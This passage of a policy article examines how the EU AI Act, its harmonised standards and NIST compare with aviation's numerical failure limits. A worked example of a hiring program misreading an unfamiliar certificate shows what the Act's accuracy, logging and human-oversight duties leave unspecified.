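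The Omnibus also covers companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. An employer who adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can count as its provider under the law. The original maker must then tell the employer about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do with a sentence in its terms of use. This duty comes closest to requiring a list of foreseeable failures.

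### How far the standards have come

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical steps. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and its *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness as separate subjects in that request.

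The first finished standard, EN 18286, covers neither. It describes a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to organise and check its own work. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. A company could follow such procedures carefully and still sell a program that misreads one certificate in ten, because the procedures don't guarantee any particular error rate.

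Other standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, and its *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), is planned for publication in January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a draft that had done well in the comment stage. They would then address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so companies may have to work with a first edition that has known problems.

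The standard on accuracy and robustness is the hardest to find. An earlier list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité had it as the second part of the trustworthiness framework. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026) lists transparency as the second part and human oversight as the third. It includes no general standard on accuracy or robustness, only a narrower draft on testing computer vision. However, it names just 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so the work may be continuing under another title. Either way, providers have no finished harmonised standard that explains what Article 15 means by "appropriate" accuracy.

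### Definitions and the American framework

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines reliability as a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is consistent but not reliable under this definition, because the result isn't the intended one. The standard defines predictability as a property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output. This differs from knowing when the system will fail. A program that writes original speeches would do badly by this definition because its output is hard to anticipate.

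The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability differently in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Unlike the ISO/IEC wording, this gives engineers a starting point for working out a failure rate, once someone has specified the time, the conditions and what counts as a failure.

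NIST's framework covers unfamiliar inputs more directly than Article 15 does. In it, a resilient system can keep working through unexpected changes and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Under the framework, organisations should document how far a system's results hold outside the conditions it was developed in, and show that it can fail safely, particularly "beyond its knowledge limits". For an image classifier, this could mean testing it on objects outside its categories and counting how often it declines to answer.

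NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. These subjects have little to do with the framework's passages on reliability.

### How aviation sets limits

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on the probability of a failure, depending on how bad it would be. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the following limits for large aeroplanes in its guidance on certification rule CS 25.1309, and American practice is similar.

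| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously or fatally injured | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

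$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers list the ways each function could fail, grade the effects by severity, and calculate the probabilities from the failure rates of parts. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

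Even aviation doesn't apply this arithmetic to programming mistakes, because software has no parts that wear out at a known rate. Confidence in software rests more on how it was developed than on a measured failure rate. The more severe a possible failure, the more strictly developers must work. For the most critical software, they trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement.

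Machine learning makes that process harder to apply. A trained network consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that carry out a given requirement. Engineers also cannot estimate a failure rate for open-ended inputs, because the rate depends on which inputs arrive. If a system processed three million test documents without an error, engineers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in a million, but only for documents of the kind tested.

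Some of the aviation method still works. Its lists begin with the effects of a failure, and a developer can list those even when the possible inputs are endless. A program that reads certificates can misread one and reject a good candidate, misread one and accept a bad candidate, decline to read one, or crash. The developer can grade these effects by severity and decide which is the least harmful, but can't reliably estimate how likely each one is.

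EASA proposes to deal with this by limiting the inputs to machine learning systems. In its 2024 concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that the training data cover them. The system must also monitor whether its inputs stay within those limits. EASA set out similar draft rules in November 2025. This approach fits a camera that helps pilots find a runway fairly well, because a developer can specify the range of runways, distances and weather, but it doesn't fit a chatbot that accepts any question.

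Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Aviation rules can therefore keep their severity scale and add AI requirements to it.

### A certificate the program has never seen

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) names hiring as a key example of high-risk use. Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs and degree certificates and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. An applicant uploads a record of short courses, a type of document the program has never processed. The program finds no degree and gives her a score of 12. The employer's staff read only applications that score 60 or more, so nobody reads hers.

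**What the provider must declare.** According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must give the accuracy that the employer can expect and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also specify the input data, but only "when appropriate". The provider may not have foreseen this document, but it could have foreseen that some applicants would send something new. A general warning that "unusual documents may reduce accuracy" might satisfy the law, but a recruiter would learn much more from a list of the documents that the provider tested, with the error rate for each.

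**What it must measure.** The provider chooses how to measure accuracy. Article 9 of the Act requires it to test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand, which at least stops it from lowering the bar after seeing the results. But an average can hide the problem. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applications contain an unfamiliar document, and the program judges 95% of the ordinary applications correctly but only 40% of these 200. Its overall accuracy is

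$$0.98\times95\%+0.02\times40\%=93.9\%.$$

The figure has dropped by about one percentage point, although the program has misjudged 120 of the 200 applicants. Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size in a random sample of 500 applications. The provider has to test unfamiliar documents separately to find the problem, but the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

**What the system must log.** Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. For a hiring program, an entry with the time and the score of 12 might be enough, but to discover the error later, someone would also need to know that the program didn't recognise the document. Providers and deployers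 must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so if an applicant complains after a year, the record of her application may already have been deleted.

Under the human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected performance, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". The article does not require the system to recognise a doubtful case and pass it to a person. In this example, the recruiter can override the score of 12 but has no reason to look at it.

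Stopping a hiring program raises the same difficulty as the minimal risk condition for driverless taxis. This is safe only if someone reads the applications that pile up. If the deadline passes and the employer treats unread applications as rejected, stopping does as much harm as a wrong score.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers the applicant another way to reach a person. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. When it allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene. But the applicant has to ask, and she probably doesn't know that the program misread her document.

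A provider could go beyond the law and add a detector that sends unfamiliar documents to a recruiter. Suppose it catches half of the 200 and also wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary applications. The recruiter would then have 590 applications to read, which would take about 49 hours at five minutes each, and could correct around 60 of the 120 errors. Article 14 requires oversight measures that are "commensurate with the risks", which leaves unclear whether 49 hours is too much.

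### Which duties have a number

| Duty in the AI Act | Figure in the law | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and consistency (Article 15) | None | The measure and the acceptable level |
| Resilience to errors (Article 15) | None | Which errors, and how much loss of performance |
| Testing (Article 9) | None | The thresholds, which the provider sets beforehand |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | None for hiring | How many errors the overseers should catch |
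| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | At least six months | Which events a hiring program records |
| Reporting a serious incident (Article 73) | 15 days in most cases | When a wrong score counts as serious |

The figures are about time, and none limits how often a system may fail. Article 14 contains one other number, a requirement that two people confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. An inspector can easily check that two people signed, but not as easily whether the second person looked properly.

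Human oversight is especially hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check duties such as keeping overseers aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness may not help much anyway, since participants in the flight simulation over-relied on the software even though the researchers had warned them it was fallible. A more useful test would be to plant known errors among the program's results and count how many the recruiters catch.

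Yes-or-no checks are easier, but they can fail to show how well a system performs. One item of compliance evidence in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could answer yes even if the system did badly in them, so an inspector still has to read the test report and decide whether the results are good enough.

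### The case for open wording and the case against

The main argument for open wording is the range of systems that the Act covers. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that it is hard to derive general criteria that are useful for such different techniques and uses. An accuracy of 95% might be excellent for predicting which students will drop out, but dangerous in a system that controls a lift. A provider can also meet a fixed threshold by making the test easier, for example by testing its hiring program only on neatly typed CVs.

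Open wording also lets the required level rise as technology improves, without a new law. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes making the wording more definite with tests for what counts as appropriate risk mitigation and criteria for adjusting controls to the risk. Judges already apply standards such as "reasonable care" in this way, and their decisions gradually clarify what the words mean.

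That process needs cases, and there will be none under Article 15 until its duties apply. In the meantime, a careful provider may spend heavily on tests that nobody requires, while a careless competitor decides that its existing accuracy is "appropriate". Buyers can't easily compare the two if each has chosen its own measure. An applicant with a wrong score would also struggle to prove that the provider broke the law, because she would first have to prove what level of accuracy was appropriate.

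The objection is strongest while the standards are missing. The Act's drafters could leave "appropriate" undefined because technical standards would define it, but the standards that matter most for reliability aren't ready. Even so, a single error limit for all high-risk systems would be a poor substitute, for the reasons CERRE gives.

A better compromise would specify what providers must measure and let each sector set the acceptable level. Rules could require every provider to report how often its system declines a case, how often it is wrong when it doesn't, and how it handles several named kinds of unfamiliar input. For agents, providers could report the scores that Rabanser and colleagues propose, once researchers have tested them on more tasks. Regulators for hiring, lifts or medical devices could then set limits according to the harm a failure causes, as aviation regulators do. The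 provider of the hiring program would have to publish the 40% next to the 93.9%, so employers would know which applications to read.
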